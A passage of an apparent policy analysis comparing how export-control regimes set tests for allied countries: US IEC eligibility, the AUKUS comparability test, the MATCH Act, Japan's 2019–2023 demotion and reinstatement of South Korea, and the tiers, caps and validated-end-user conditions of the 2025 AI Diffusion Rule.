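| September 6 | Italy, United Kingdom | All listed items |
| September 6 | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Spain | Some items |
| September 17 | Finland | All listed items |
| September 17 | Denmark | Some items (Japan also gained more) |
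| November 1 | Norway | All listed items |
| December 2 | Netherlands | All listed items |
| December 2 | New Zealand, Slovenia | Some items |

The procedure is quick. BIS updates a table on its website and then publishes a short rule that points to the new version. It posted additions on September 17 and published the accompanying rule, *Updated License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024), on October 16.

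It is harder to tell whether the exception persuaded any country to adopt the controls. Eight countries qualified on the first day, so they must have acted before BIS offered the exception, and BIS described the controls as the product of "extensive discussions with international partners". The benefit to close allies was also modest, because the same rule gave license applications for any country in Group A:1 a presumption of approval. An ally that did not adopt the controls was therefore more likely to face paperwork and delay than refusal. Any country could qualify by meeting the test, but all 14 that had done so by December 2, 2024 were already in A:5, the most trusted group.

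BIS still decides which countries are listed. It wrote that it would revise the table "as additional countries implement these controls", which sounds close to a promise, but it set no deadline for a decision and no way to appeal. The phrase "substantially align" also leaves room for disagreement. BIS could still leave out a country that met the test, although it would have difficulty explaining why, because anyone could compare that country's controls with the US ones.

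### The December 2024 exemption for chip-making equipment

On December 2, 2024, the day the Netherlands qualified for IEC, BIS put a much harsher rule into effect. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended US control to chip-making equipment built abroad, including machines that contained chips made with American technology. CSIS concluded that the rule effectively treated every chip in the world as American. A Dutch or Japanese manufacturer could have needed US permission to sell its own machine to a Chinese factory.

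BIS exempted chip-making equipment exported from 33 listed countries, on the grounds that their own controls were comparable. This was plausible for the two most important suppliers, the Netherlands and Japan. The Netherlands had required licenses for advanced equipment since 2023, and Japan announced controls on 23 types of equipment the same year.

For other countries it is less convincing. The 33 countries were the members of A:5 except Argentina, India, South Korea and Turkey. They included Austria, Greece, Ireland and Poland, none of which had qualified for any item under IEC by that date. BIS seems to have started from a list of trusted countries and removed a few, rather than checking each country's law against a standard. This may have mattered little, because many of the 33 make hardly any such equipment.

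South Korea makes chipmaking equipment and had been in A:5 since 2011, but its exporters now needed American licenses for sales that Dutch and Japanese companies could make under their own governments' rules. BIS published a list of exempt countries but no checklist that South Korea could follow to join it. BIS chose the countries itself, and a country with comparable controls had no right to be added.

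### The AUKUS comparability test

Congress set a stricter test for Australia and Britain. In 2021 the two countries formed AUKUS, a security partnership with the United States that covers nuclear-powered submarines and other advanced military technology, but American arms-export rules slowed the sharing of that technology. The National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024, which became law on December 22, 2023, offered each country an exemption from most arms licensing if it had export controls "comparable to those of the United States" and gave the United States a comparable exemption from its own controls.

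The act tied comparability to requirements already in the Arms Export Control Act. These included American approval before anyone re-exported US weapons to a third country, binding commitments from the final users, a watchlist of suspect buyers, and cooperation with American law enforcement. The president had 120 days to decide whether each country qualified and report to Congress, though in practice the State Department made the decision.

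On April 19, 2024, one day before the deadline, the department reported that neither country qualified yet. It expected to finish the work within another 120 days. Australia's parliament had passed the Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act three weeks earlier. That law made it an offense to pass controlled military or dual-use technology to certain foreigners inside Australia without a permit, and restricted some re-exports and services. It exempted most such dealings with Britain and the United States. Britain's National Security Act 2023 had created new offenses for disclosing protected information, and Britain prepared an open license for trade with its two partners.

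The State Department certified both countries on August 15, 2024, and the exemption took effect on September 1, the same day as Australia's new law. The exemption doesn't cover a list of especially sensitive technologies, and companies have to enroll as authorized users.

A refusal under this system was harder to hide than one under IEC or the December exemption. The department had to give Congress an answer by a fixed date, and its first refusal led to a second decision 118 days later. Washington still decided what counted as "comparable", so neither country could be certain of passing. Congress had named the only two candidates, so Japan could not have become eligible even by copying the Australian law word for word.

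BIS did not apply this comparability test to the dual-use goods it controls. It removed most of its remaining license requirements for Australia and Britain on the same day that the State Department found their export control systems not yet comparable to the US system.

### The MATCH Act's deadline

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would also ask allies to adopt controls like America's, but it would penalize those that did not. Its sponsors object that American equipment makers face stricter limits on sales to China than their foreign competitors do. In a statement released by Senate Democrats, the Republican senator Pete Ricketts argued that the current arrangement "puts American companies last".

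The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), introduced on April 2, and the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), introduced on April 13, have the same basic timetable. Within 60 days of enactment, US agencies would list the critical chip-making equipment and the chip plants of concern, and begin asking allied supplier countries to restrict trade. Those countries would be asked to block sales of the equipment throughout China and other countries of concern, and to block sales and servicing at the listed plants. After 150 days, the agencies would have to decide which allies had complied. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, for governments taking verifiable steps. They would then have to apply American controls to equipment from any country that still fell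 short.

Under the gentler Senate version, officials would assess each country separately. Before imposing controls, they would have to certify that diplomacy had failed and that further delay would materially harm national security. The Senate sponsors called an agreement backed by positive incentives "the best and most sustainable path to alignment".

Both bills state the test an ally must meet, and both accept policies with the "same practical effect" as the American controls. An ally that met the test before the deadline would avoid the new controls. If it met the test later, the agencies "may" lift the controls but wouldn't have to. If the agencies found that an ally had later weakened its own controls, however, they would have to reimpose the American ones within 60 days.

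CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that a common deadline could overcome allies' reluctance to adopt the restrictions, if they believed Washington would enforce it on all of them. Even allies that share American concerns hesitate, because the restrictions only work if everyone adopts them and no country wants to be the first to give up Chinese customers.

Dutch foreign trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma objected to the MATCH Act, telling parliament on November 26 that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it", according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). He wanted the act removed from the annual defense bill and planned to seek support from other European governments. The Netherlands had qualified for every item under IEC two years earlier, but IEC required a government to license certain goods, whereas the MATCH Act would require it to refuse those licenses, which would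 reduce sales at the Dutch equipment maker ASML.

Dutch lobbying had not succeeded by December 9, 2026. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the House had put the MATCH Act and two other export-control bills into its final version of the defense bill, and that Congress was on track to pass the defense bill within days.

Even a willing ally might struggle to comply in time. CSIS found that EU countries have no export-control power to restrict particular foreign companies and must use sanctions law instead, while Japan's list of restricted companies covers only weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses. Blocking sales to named Chinese chip plants could therefore require new legislation. The MATCH Act would give allies 240 days, including the extension. Australia and Britain took 237 days to qualify for their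 exemption after the signing of the act that set the test, even though they wanted the exemption and had started changing their laws before Congress set the test.

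## Japan's removal and reinstatement of South Korea, 2019–2023

Japan removed South Korea from its list of most trusted export destinations in August 2019 and restored it in July 2023. South Korea was the first country Japan had ever removed from the list, according to an AFP story carried by BSS (2019). The two governments disagreed about why Japan had made the decision, and they had no agreed criteria for reversing it.

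### Japan's four groups

Japan lists its most trusted destinations in Appended Table 3 of its Export Trade Control Order. Exporters used to call them "white countries". In August 2019, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which runs the controls, renamed these destinations Group A and sorted all others into three more groups (*輸出貿易管理令の一部を改正する政令が閣議決定されました*, 2019).

| Group | Destinations |
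|---|---|
| A | The countries in Appended Table 3 |
| B | Other members of the export control regimes that meet "certain requirements" |
| C | Everywhere not in A, B or D |
| D | Destinations under a UN arms embargo, plus Iran, Iraq and North Korea |

Before the demotion, Group A had 27 countries, and South Korea was the only one in Asia. METI describes Group A countries as regime members that apply their export controls rigorously, but METI itself decides what counts as rigorous. *What Is a "White Country"?* (Hamamoto, 2026) points out that METI has not published the "certain requirements" for Group B either.

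Japanese exporters need a license for goods on the control list, whatever the destination. For shipments to Group A countries, they can use a general bulk license, which covers many shipments for up to three years and requires only fairly simple internal checks. In 2019, exports to Group A countries were also exempt from "catch-all" controls, which require a license for goods not on the control list if the exporter knows, or METI warns it, that the goods may help someone develop weapons.

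South Korea lost both advantages on August 28, 2019, when Japan moved it to Group B, but the practical change was smaller than many news reports suggested. CISTEC, a Japanese organization that advises companies on export controls, wrote in *On the Update of the Application of Export Controls* (2019) that exporters could still use a "special general" bulk license, which METI gives to companies with stricter compliance systems. That license covered basically the same goods, and CISTEC expected large international companies to hold one already. The demotion therefore probably mattered most to smaller exporters. South Korea also kept better terms than other regime members outside Group A, according to CISTEC's *On the Revision to the Application of Export Controls Dated August 7* (2019).

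### The three chipmaking materials

METI announced a separate measure on the same day that it proposed the demotion, July 1, 2019. From July 4, exporters could no longer use bulk licenses to send South Korea three materials:

- hydrogen fluoride, which chipmakers use to etch and clean silicon wafers;
- photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical for printing circuit patterns;
- fluorinated polyimide, which goes into flexible displays.

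Exporters had to apply for a license for each contract and provide documents such as a certificate of end use. The standard processing time was 90 days, but METI could decide faster, and it announced the first approval on August 8. METI could have imposed this requirement without removing South Korea from Group A, and in 2023 it lifted the two restrictions four months apart.

The materials mattered far more to South Korea than the bulk license did, because its chip and display makers depended on them. In 2018 Japan supplied 88% of South Korea's photoresist imports by value, 32% of its hydrogen fluoride and 21% of its fluorinated polyimide, according to Makioka and Zhang's *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (2024).

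### Japan's reasons and South Korea's suspicion

METI's first explanation was vague. In its July 1 announcement, *大韓民国向け輸出管理の運用の見直しについて* (2019), METI wrote that trust between the two countries had been seriously damaged and that there had been "inappropriate" cases in exports involving South Korea, but it did not describe the cases.

METI also gave three specific reasons. It thought South Korea's export-control organization was weak and that the country lacked a proper legal basis for catch-all controls on conventional weapons, and officials from the two countries had not held their regular policy talks since June 2016. South Korea could fix the first two problems by itself and the third with Japan's cooperation, but it was much less clear how South Korea could restore trust.

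South Korea believed that Japan was retaliating for a 2018 decision by South Korea's Supreme Court. The court had ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans whom they had forced to work during the Second World War, when Japan ruled Korea. Japan objected that a 1965 treaty had already settled such claims. In a note to the Associated Press, reported by CJME, South Korea called the curbs on the three materials a "politically-motivated, disguised restriction on trade". Japan denied this, and in August 2019 METI described the demotion as merely the end of a preference that no other Asian country had received.

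METI's own reference to damaged trust made the South Korean interpretation plausible, as did the timing. METI had some grounds for concern, since it later referred to violations that South Korea had dealt with under its own law. But it also confirmed in 2023 that, in the hydrogen fluoride case, nobody had used the material in the way METI had feared.

### South Korea's response

South Korea demoted Japan in return. Until then, its published criterion had put members of all four multilateral export control regimes in the favorable "Ka" region and every other country in "Na". Japan belonged to all four, so South Korea split Ka in two and put Japan in the new lower half, Ka-2. From September 2019, exporters to Japan had to submit five documents instead of three for an individual license, and officials had up to 15 days instead of five to review an application, according to CISTEC's translation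 of the announcement. Meeting the published criterion did not protect Japan, because South Korea could add another one.

The dispute spread beyond trade in August 2019, when South Korea decided to end an agreement with Japan on sharing military intelligence. It suspended that decision in November. South Korea also brought a complaint about the three materials to the World Trade Organization (WTO), but put the complaint on hold when the two sides agreed to resume policy talks.

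South Korea worked on the weaknesses Japan had named. In 2019 it added 14 people, a 25% increase, to the staff of the institute that supports its export controls, according to Asia Economy's *Industry Minister Urges Measures to Restore Japan Export Restrictions to Previous Levels*. It amended its Foreign Trade Act in March 2020 to clarify the legal basis for catch-all controls. In May the trade ministry turned its trade security division into a larger bureau with more license examiners. Officials from the two countries also held policy talks in December 2019 and March 2020.

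On May 12, 2020, the South Korean trade official Lee Ho-hyun announced that his government had met all of Japan's demands, as Moon reported in *Japan, Reveal Solutions for 3 Major Regulatory Items and Whitelist*. Lee added that ten months of exports under individual licenses had caused no problems, and asked Japan to explain by the end of the month how it would restore the earlier arrangements. Japan did not restore them. South Korea had treated Japan's reasons for the demotion as conditions for reversing it, but METI had not committed to reinstating South Korea once those concerns were addressed.

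South Korea revived its WTO complaint in June 2020, and the WTO set up a panel on July 29. The panel never issued a ruling.

### What happened to trade

Makioka and Zhang estimated the effect of the licensing change by comparing trade in the restricted materials with trade in products the change did not cover. They found that Japanese exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea fell by 96.8%, but found no such decline for photoresist or fluorinated polyimide.

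Part of the difference may come from the trade statistics. CISTEC noted that the license requirement covered most of the high-purity hydrogen fluoride used in chipmaking, but only advanced grades of the other two materials. The study used broad product categories that would also include the uncontrolled grades. A fall in exports of the most advanced photoresist could therefore be hard to see in the totals.

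The loss of hydrogen fluoride sales hurt Japanese suppliers quickly. At Stella Chemifa, one of the main producers, sales fell by 21% and operating profit by 88% in the third quarter of 2019 compared with a year earlier, according to Asia Economy's *Japan Grants Additional Permission for Hydrogen Fluoride Exports... What's Behind It?*. South Korea's imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride were 86% lower in 2020 than in 2018. They grew by 34% in 2021, according to Asia Economy's *3 Years of Japan's Export Restrictions*, but remained below a fifth of their 2018 level.

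South Korea first bought more hydrogen fluoride from Taiwan and then produced more at home. Japan's share of these imports fell, but two Asia Economy articles differ on how much. *Resolving Supply Uncertainty of Photoresists with 70% Dependency Rate* reports a drop from 32.2% to 7.7% by the time Japan lifted the curbs, while *Dependence on SoBuJang Decreased* reports a drop of 11.4 percentage points.

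Photoresist was harder to replace. Japan's share of South Korea's photoresist imports fell from 93.2% in 2018 to 77.4% in 2022. This measure gives a slightly higher starting share than Makioka and Zhang's. The share fell further to 65.4% by 2024, according to SemiMedia (2025). South Korea had been back in Group A for months by then, so regaining its status had not stopped the shift away from Japanese suppliers.

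The South Korean government spent heavily to encourage this, including 248.5 billion won for research and development on materials, parts and equipment immediately after the curbs. But *Firm Responses to Export Controls* (Baek, Hayakawa and Park, 2026) found no evidence that the subsidies made listed companies do more research, although the companies became more profitable. Companies that could already make the controlled materials mostly expanded their factories and sold more. South Korean producers of hydrogen fluoride, at least, seem to have needed customers more than new technology. Before 2019, a chipmaker had little reason to switch from a Japanese supplier it trusted.

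Japanese companies kept some of this business. Makioka and Zhang found that Japanese companies' South Korean affiliates increased local production after the curbs, so some suppliers kept their customers by making the goods there. In those cases, Japan still lost the exports and some of the factory work.

Some of the decline in trade with Japan had causes other than the export controls. Japan's share of all South Korean imports fell below 10% in 2019 for the first time since records began in 1965, but its share of imported materials and components rose slightly, as Kim reported in *The Paradox of Japan's Export Restrictions*. The estimates for the three materials don't measure the effect of losing Group A status, which was probably much smaller because most large exporters could keep shipping under another bulk license.

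### The return to Group A

The two governments undid nearly four years of restrictions in less than five months.

| Date in 2023 | Step |
|---|---|
| March 6 | South Korea announces a foundation to compensate forced-labor victims from donations, and suspends its WTO case |
| March 16 | METI finds that South Korea's controls have improved and agrees to lift the curbs on the three materials |
| March 23 | Bulk licenses become available again for the three materials |
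| April 24 | South Korea returns Japan to its most favorable tier |
| April 28 | METI finds South Korea's controls as effective as Japan's and proposes its return to Group A |
| June 27 | Japan's cabinet approves the change |
| July 21 | South Korea is back in Group A |

In its reply to public comments, *輸出貿易管理令の一部を改正する政令案に対する意見公募の結果について* (2023), METI maintained that it had judged only South Korea's export controls and had not taken any political or diplomatic circumstances into account. Its officials had held eight days of talks in April and visited the South Korean authorities. They reported that South Korea had added licensing staff, had laws broadly equivalent to Japan's, and was working with its customs service to stop goods being diverted to third countries, including North Korea. They also pointed to a record of legitimate shipments under individual licenses, which was much longer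 in 2023 than when Lee cited it in 2020.

These improvements were real, but they don't explain when Japan eased its restrictions. South Korea had made the main legal and staffing changes by May 2020, and Japan did not act on them for almost three years. Japan then agreed to lift the first restrictions on the day the two countries' leaders met in Tokyo, ten days after South Korea announced its compensation plan. METI's release that day, *Japan-Korea Export Control Policy Dialogue Held* (2023), also cited South Korea's promise to withdraw its WTO complaint against Japan as part of the basis for the decision, although withdrawing the complaint did not improve South Korea's ability to prevent diversion.

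A more charitable interpretation is that Japan needed cooperative talks to verify the changes, and the talks had stalled in 2020. Better relations would then have made the inspection possible without affecting its result. South Korea's return would still have depended on politics as well as on its controls. Most likely, the improved controls gave METI a defensible reason to reinstate South Korea, and the political settlement determined when it did so.

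### The cost of having no agreed test

South Korea changed its law and reorganized a ministry to satisfy Japan, then spent another three years in Group B without knowing what was still missing. If the two countries had agreed on a test for reinstatement, South Korea could have asked for a decision in 2020, and METI would have had to accept the changes or say what else was needed.

Japan's problem was that it could not easily show that it had demoted or reinstated South Korea for security reasons. METI received 7,917 public comments on the reinstatement. Some people supported it, but others suspected political pressure or asked METI to publish what had improved and how it had judged the improvement. METI declined to give details of what the two sides had confirmed, citing both countries' security. One commenter argued that if South Korea could qualify after such a short review, many countries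 outside Group A should qualify too, and Japan would struggle to explain to them why they did not.

A written test for Group A membership would not have settled the dispute over forced labor. If Japan did want to use the restrictions as leverage in that dispute, a test that South Korea could pass by improving its export controls would have weakened that leverage, so Japan would have had a reason to refuse it. Even with such a test, METI could have kept requiring individual licenses for the three materials, and that requirement did most of the economic damage.

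In July 2023, the two ministries agreed on a memorandum that commits them to hold regular talks and to meet "without delay" if either finds an inappropriate situation (METI, *Japan-Korea Export Control Policy Dialogue Held*, 2023). Each government can expect a chance to answer the other's concerns, but the published terms don't require either to wait for those talks before moving the other to a more restrictive tier. They also set no conditions for moving it back.

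## The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

In January 2025, the United States sorted the world's countries into three tiers for exports of advanced AI chips, but it did not say how a country could reach the top tier. Japan had likewise never published what a country had to do to get back into Group A. The U.S. rule was far more detailed than what Japan published, and even specified the guard patrols that a trusted data center would need.

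The Bureau of Industry and Security put the AI Diffusion Rule into effect on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it, and until January 2026 to meet the strictest security requirements.

### Why BIS wanted a worldwide rule

The rule grew partly out of frustration with negotiating one deal at a time. In 2023, BIS extended its license requirement for advanced chips to countries such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia because officials worried about diversion and remote access by Chinese institutions. Washington granted some licenses for the UAE only after months of talks, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025). During those talks, the Emirati company G42 divested from Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and took Microsoft as a partner. The Biden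 administration liked the result but wanted standard terms because the process was too slow to repeat country by country.

Besides preventing diversion, BIS wanted companies to build the large clusters of chips needed to train the most advanced models in places with "comparatively low risks of diversion or misuse". A trained model's abilities are stored in its weights, which are numbers that anyone with access can copy, and BIS wanted companies to store the weights of the most advanced American models abroad only under strict security. It argued that a slower spread of these models would also give people time to understand each generation and develop safeguards.

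The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) went further and referred to "keeping frontier training at home". A country that wants a higher tier can reduce the risk of diversion by inspecting data centers and prosecuting smugglers. But if Washington simply wants the most advanced training to happen in the United States, better enforcement in Malaysia would not serve that aim.

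### The three tiers

BIS began by requiring a license to send advanced chips to any country, including Britain and Japan. It then relaxed the requirement by different amounts for different countries.

| Tier | Countries | Terms for advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 partners | No license and no cap if the buyer makes certain promises |
| Middle | All countries in neither of the other tiers | Small purchases without a license; approval presumed up to a national cap, then a policy of denial |
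| Bottom | Country Group D:5 and Macau | Presumption of denial |

The 18 partners were Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. A buyer in one of these places had to certify, among other things, that it would not pass the chips to companies from outside the top tier without permission. It also could not rent them to such companies for training the most advanced models. The license exception covered only companies whose ultimate parent had its headquarters in the top tier, so an Indian company's data center in Germany did not qualify.

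The rule's effect on middle-tier countries depended on the controls they already faced. Buyers in the Gulf and Central Asia had previously needed a license for any advanced chip. Under the rule, they could make small purchases without one and expect approval for larger orders up to the cap. Buyers in countries such as Poland, Singapore and Brazil had not needed a license before, so the rule left them worse off.

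The bottom tier kept its existing restrictions. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, it included Haiti and the Central African Republic as well as China and Russia. Since the middle tier took in every country not placed elsewhere, a country that left Country Group D:5 when its arms embargo ended, as Cambodia did in 2026, would have moved up without any decision about chips.

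BIS limited where chips could go much more than who could use AI. People in middle-tier countries could still use the most advanced American models over the internet. A separate license exception protected the supply chain by letting private companies in these countries develop, make and store chips without using up the national cap.

### How BIS chose the 18 partners

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave two criteria for the top tier. A country's government had to have measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and the country needed an "ecosystem" that would encourage companies to use advanced AI in ways that served the shared security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies. BIS published no scores or thresholds for either criterion, did not explain how it had assessed particular countries, and set out no procedure for applying.

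Membership of the export control regimes doesn't explain which countries were in the top tier. The country table in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exceptions* shows 12 countries that belonged to all four regimes but were in the middle tier: Argentina, Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Luxembourg, Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and Turkey. Taiwan belonged to none but was in the top tier. Alliances don't explain the tiers either, since 19 of NATO's 32 members were in the middle tier. The rule also split the European Union, putting 10 of its 27 members in the top tier.

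The top tier most closely matches the list of countries that qualified for License Exception Implemented Export Controls, a 2024 exception for countries that had adopted controls equivalent to America's on other technologies, such as quantum computers. Of the 14 countries that had qualified by December 2, 2024, all but Slovenia were in the top tier six weeks later, as were five that had not qualified: Belgium, Ireland, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan.

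CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* offered a possible explanation for the choice of partners. It grouped them into members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, close Western allies, and countries important to the chip industry. It suggested that an unofficial second test may have been whether a country's re-export controls and enforcement resembled America's. It also gave possible reasons for leaving out other countries, such as India's history of nonalignment, Swiss neutrality, and the risk of diversion in Southeast Asia and Eastern Europe.

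These explanations are plausible, but a government couldn't do much with them because it couldn't tell from the rule or the list which one applied. Poland could hire more inspectors if it was in the middle tier because of weak enforcement, but that wouldn't help if BIS thought its AI industry was too small or simply wanted a short list.

### The country cap

BIS gave each middle-tier country the same cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027. With the H100's score of 15,832 TPP, that comes to:

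790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100 equivalents

The cap was a total for the whole period, so a country that used it up in 2025 would get no more until after 2027 unless it obtained an increase. Chips exported before 2025 did not count toward the cap, and chips that broke or left the country stopped counting. BIS planned to publish each country's running total and to review annually the allocations for later years.

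The cap was the same for India and Iceland. BIS did not explain how it chose the number, and *Computational Resource Control*, from the Indian defense research institute IDSA, pointed to ambiguity in the methods behind the country allocations. The cap was large for most countries. CSIS estimated that 50,000 H100s would cost roughly $1.25 billion. Within a country, access was first come, first served, so a foreign company could use up part of the cap before local companies applied.

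Small purchases fell outside the cap. A buyer in the middle tier could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a license:

26,900,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 1,700 H100 equivalents

The White House described the exemption as covering orders of up to about 1,700 chips, but the limit applied to everything a buyer received from all suppliers in a calendar year. It also covered the buyer's ultimate parent, so a company could not multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. But BIS did not limit the number of buyers, so thirty unrelated buyers, each taking the full amount, could have imported more computing power in one year than the national cap allowed in three. To catch unusual patterns, BIS required exporters to report these sales and to give advance notice of shipments of about 200 H100s or more.

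The cap bought fewer and fewer chips as the chips improved. CSIS calculated that 50,000 H100s were equivalent to about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, or about 13,200 GB300s. The second figure implies a score of about 60,000 TPP for a GB300:

50,000 × 15,832 ÷ 60,000 ≈ 13,200 GB300s

CSIS expected the number to fall to about 6,400 of the chips available in 2027, assuming that performance would double every 1.9 years. The limit for small purchases would shrink in the same way, from 1,700 H100s to fewer than 450 GB300s.

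A country with 13,200 GB300s would have as much computing power, measured by total processing performance (TPP), as one with 50,000 H100s.

At first the cap was probably looser than BIS's stated aim required. BIS wanted middle-tier users to be able to develop any model "short of the frontier", and it set its new controls on model weights at 10²⁶ training operations, a level that no existing model had reached, according to the Carnegie Endowment. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If a country had put its whole allocation in one cluster and run it at 40% of peak speed, training a model of that size would have taken about two months:

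50,000 × 990 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

10²⁶ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 5 million seconds, or 58 days

In practice many buyers would have shared the chips, and few countries had a company that could attempt such a project. But the cap would mainly have stopped countries from keeping up after 2025, when leading developers were planning clusters many times larger.

### Universal validated end users

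The national cap was less restrictive than it looked because it did not apply to validated end users (VEUs). The rule split VEU status for data centers into universal and national versions.

Universal status was for companies with headquarters in the top tier, such as Microsoft and Google. With one authorization they could build data centers anywhere outside D:5 and Macau, as long as they kept within limits on location:

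- A US company had to keep at least 50% of its AI computing power in the United States.
- Any universal VEU had to keep at least 75% in top-tier countries, including the United States.
- It could put no more than 7% in any one country outside the top tier.

An American company that owned the equivalent of 1 million H100s would have to keep 500,000 of them in the United States and at least another 250,000 there or in partner countries. It could place the remaining 250,000 in the middle tier, but no more than 70,000 in any one country, so it would need at least four countries to use its full allowance.

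That one company could still put more chips in Malaysia than Malaysia's national cap allowed, and none of them would count against the cap. BIS set the company's limit as a percentage, so it would rise as the company grew, while the national cap stayed fixed. A middle-tier government would therefore have had a strong reason to court American cloud companies if it wanted large data centers on its territory, but it would have gained much less if it wanted its own companies to own the chips.

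The 50% rule makes more sense as a way to keep the largest clusters in the United States than as a way to prevent diversion. BIS considered Canada and Britain safe enough to receive unlimited chips, so an American company that kept 60% of its computing power in those two countries would hardly have increased the risk of diversion.

### National validated end users

A company from the middle tier could apply for national status. It needed a separate authorization for each country where it wanted to operate, and its limit in each rose on a published schedule. Converted into H100s, the steps come out at almost exactly round numbers:

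| Period | Limit per company and country (million TPP) | H100 equivalents | National cap as a share of this limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 | 40,000 | 125% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 | 50% |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 | 18% |
| 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 | 16% |

BIS based this schedule on its estimate of the clusters needed to train the most advanced models, and set the limits about 12 months, "or one generation", behind. The last column shows how quickly the ordinary national cap would have fallen behind by BIS's estimate. The cap would have let a whole country buy more than a single validated company could at the start of 2025, but less than a sixth as much as the company by 2027.

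Several national validated end users (VEUs) could operate in the same country, each with its own limit. A company's chips stopped counting against the national cap once it had this status, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Five such companies in India could have owned the equivalent of 1.6 million H100s by 2027. BIS intended the cap to push companies to seek VEU status, because it wanted them to accept its security conditions.

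Those conditions filled 19 paragraphs. Among other things, a company had to:

- have no ties to military or intelligence bodies covered by US export restrictions;
- stop depending on advanced chips and certain networking equipment made by companies from D:5 countries or Macau;
- screen everyone who had unescorted access to its data centers;
- have guards on patrol around the clock, or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time;
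- report its chips to BIS twice a year and let officials inspect its records and facilities.

An applicant for national status also had to give BIS a list of its current and potential customers and show that it could verify its chips were still in the approved country.

Universal VEUs had to meet most of the same conditions, but BIS committed to deciding their complete applications within 30 days, "as appropriate", and to adding no further requirements. It set no such deadline for national applications and kept the right to add conditions depending on the country. CSIS thought this difference could determine who used a new data center. Owners usually borrow heavily to build data centers, so an owner in Malaysia with empty racks might lease the space to an American company that could install chips at once, rather than wait for its own approval.

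A middle-tier company might also have needed its government's help. One paragraph of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule made a company eligible for national status only if its government had an arrangement with the United States. Another provided only that officials "may" first seek assurances from the host government, and CSIS described these assurances as "strongly encouraged". If BIS had applied the stricter wording, a company could have met every security requirement and still failed because its government would not sign an arrangement. The company could also lose its status if either government later ended the arrangement.

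### Government assurances

If a government gave the United States suitable assurances, BIS could also raise the country's cap by up to 100%, to 1.58 billion TPP, or roughly 100,000 H100s. A single national VEU could have owned almost exactly that much computing power by the end of 2025.

The rule described the assurances only as a commitment to protect advanced chips in a way "consistent with U.S. national security interests". The White House described them more broadly, saying that governments would align their export controls, technology security and clean energy efforts with those of the United States. The rule's description of the assurances did not mention clean energy, so governments could not be sure whether their energy policies would count. BIS published no model agreement and set no deadline for a decision. Even the five elements that CoCom had asked of non-members in the 1980s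 were more specific about what a government had to change.

The State and Commerce Departments could open talks with a foreign government themselves, or a company could prompt them by asking in its license application to exceed the cap and naming the foreign officials to contact. If the US government accepted the country's assurances, BIS would add the country to a public list. Other governments could see which countries had succeeded, but the rule did not guarantee that they would see the terms.

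### More chips without a higher tier

Neither assurances nor VEU status moved a country into the top tier. CSIS compared the tiers to classes of travel and concluded that "an upgrade to business class is possible, but first-class is off-limits". BIS listed the top-tier countries in one part of its supplement and reserved a separate part for countries that had given assurances, which would still have had a cap, though a higher one.

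| Change | Who could seek it | Published conditions | Deadline for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to double the national cap | A middle-tier government, or a company asking BIS to approach it | A general commitment to protect chips | None |
| National VEU status | A company from outside D:5 and Macau | Detailed, but BIS could add more | None |
| Universal VEU status | A company from the top tier | Detailed, with no additions | 30 days, "as appropriate" |
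| Entry to the top tier | No procedure | Two general criteria | None |

National VEU status is the closest thing in this table to a defined route, but it was a route for companies. If enough companies had qualified, a middle-tier country could have had more computing power than many top-tier countries. That might have been enough for a government that mainly wanted jobs, investment and good AI services.

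VEU status would not have given a middle-tier country's companies the same freedom as companies in the top tier. A VEU could not train a closed model above 10²⁶ operations in a middle-tier country without permission from BIS, however many chips it owned there. A national VEU that wanted to expand abroad had to apply again for each country, while an American competitor only had to give notice. A VEU's access would also have depended on a status that BIS could revoke. Access for top-tier countries was not guaranteed either, because BIS can withdraw any license exception without notice, but they did not have to keep justifying it.

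BIS did not explain why it offered no route to the top tier. It may have expected to add countries later by amending the rule, as it has usually done with other lists. But a written route would also have conflicted with part of the rule's purpose. If Singapore could have joined by preventing diversion, its companies would have been free to build clusters of any size and train frontier models there. BIS would have found that much less acceptable if, besides preventing diversion, it wanted the largest clusters to stay with a few allies, and mostly in the United States. CSIS nevertheless recommended clear requirements for moving to a less restrictive tier.

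### The empty list

No country ever appeared on the published list for governments that had given assurances. Nothing is listed under the heading for these countries in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), last updated on February 25, 2025, or in the version of the bureau's regulations current on December 7, 2025.

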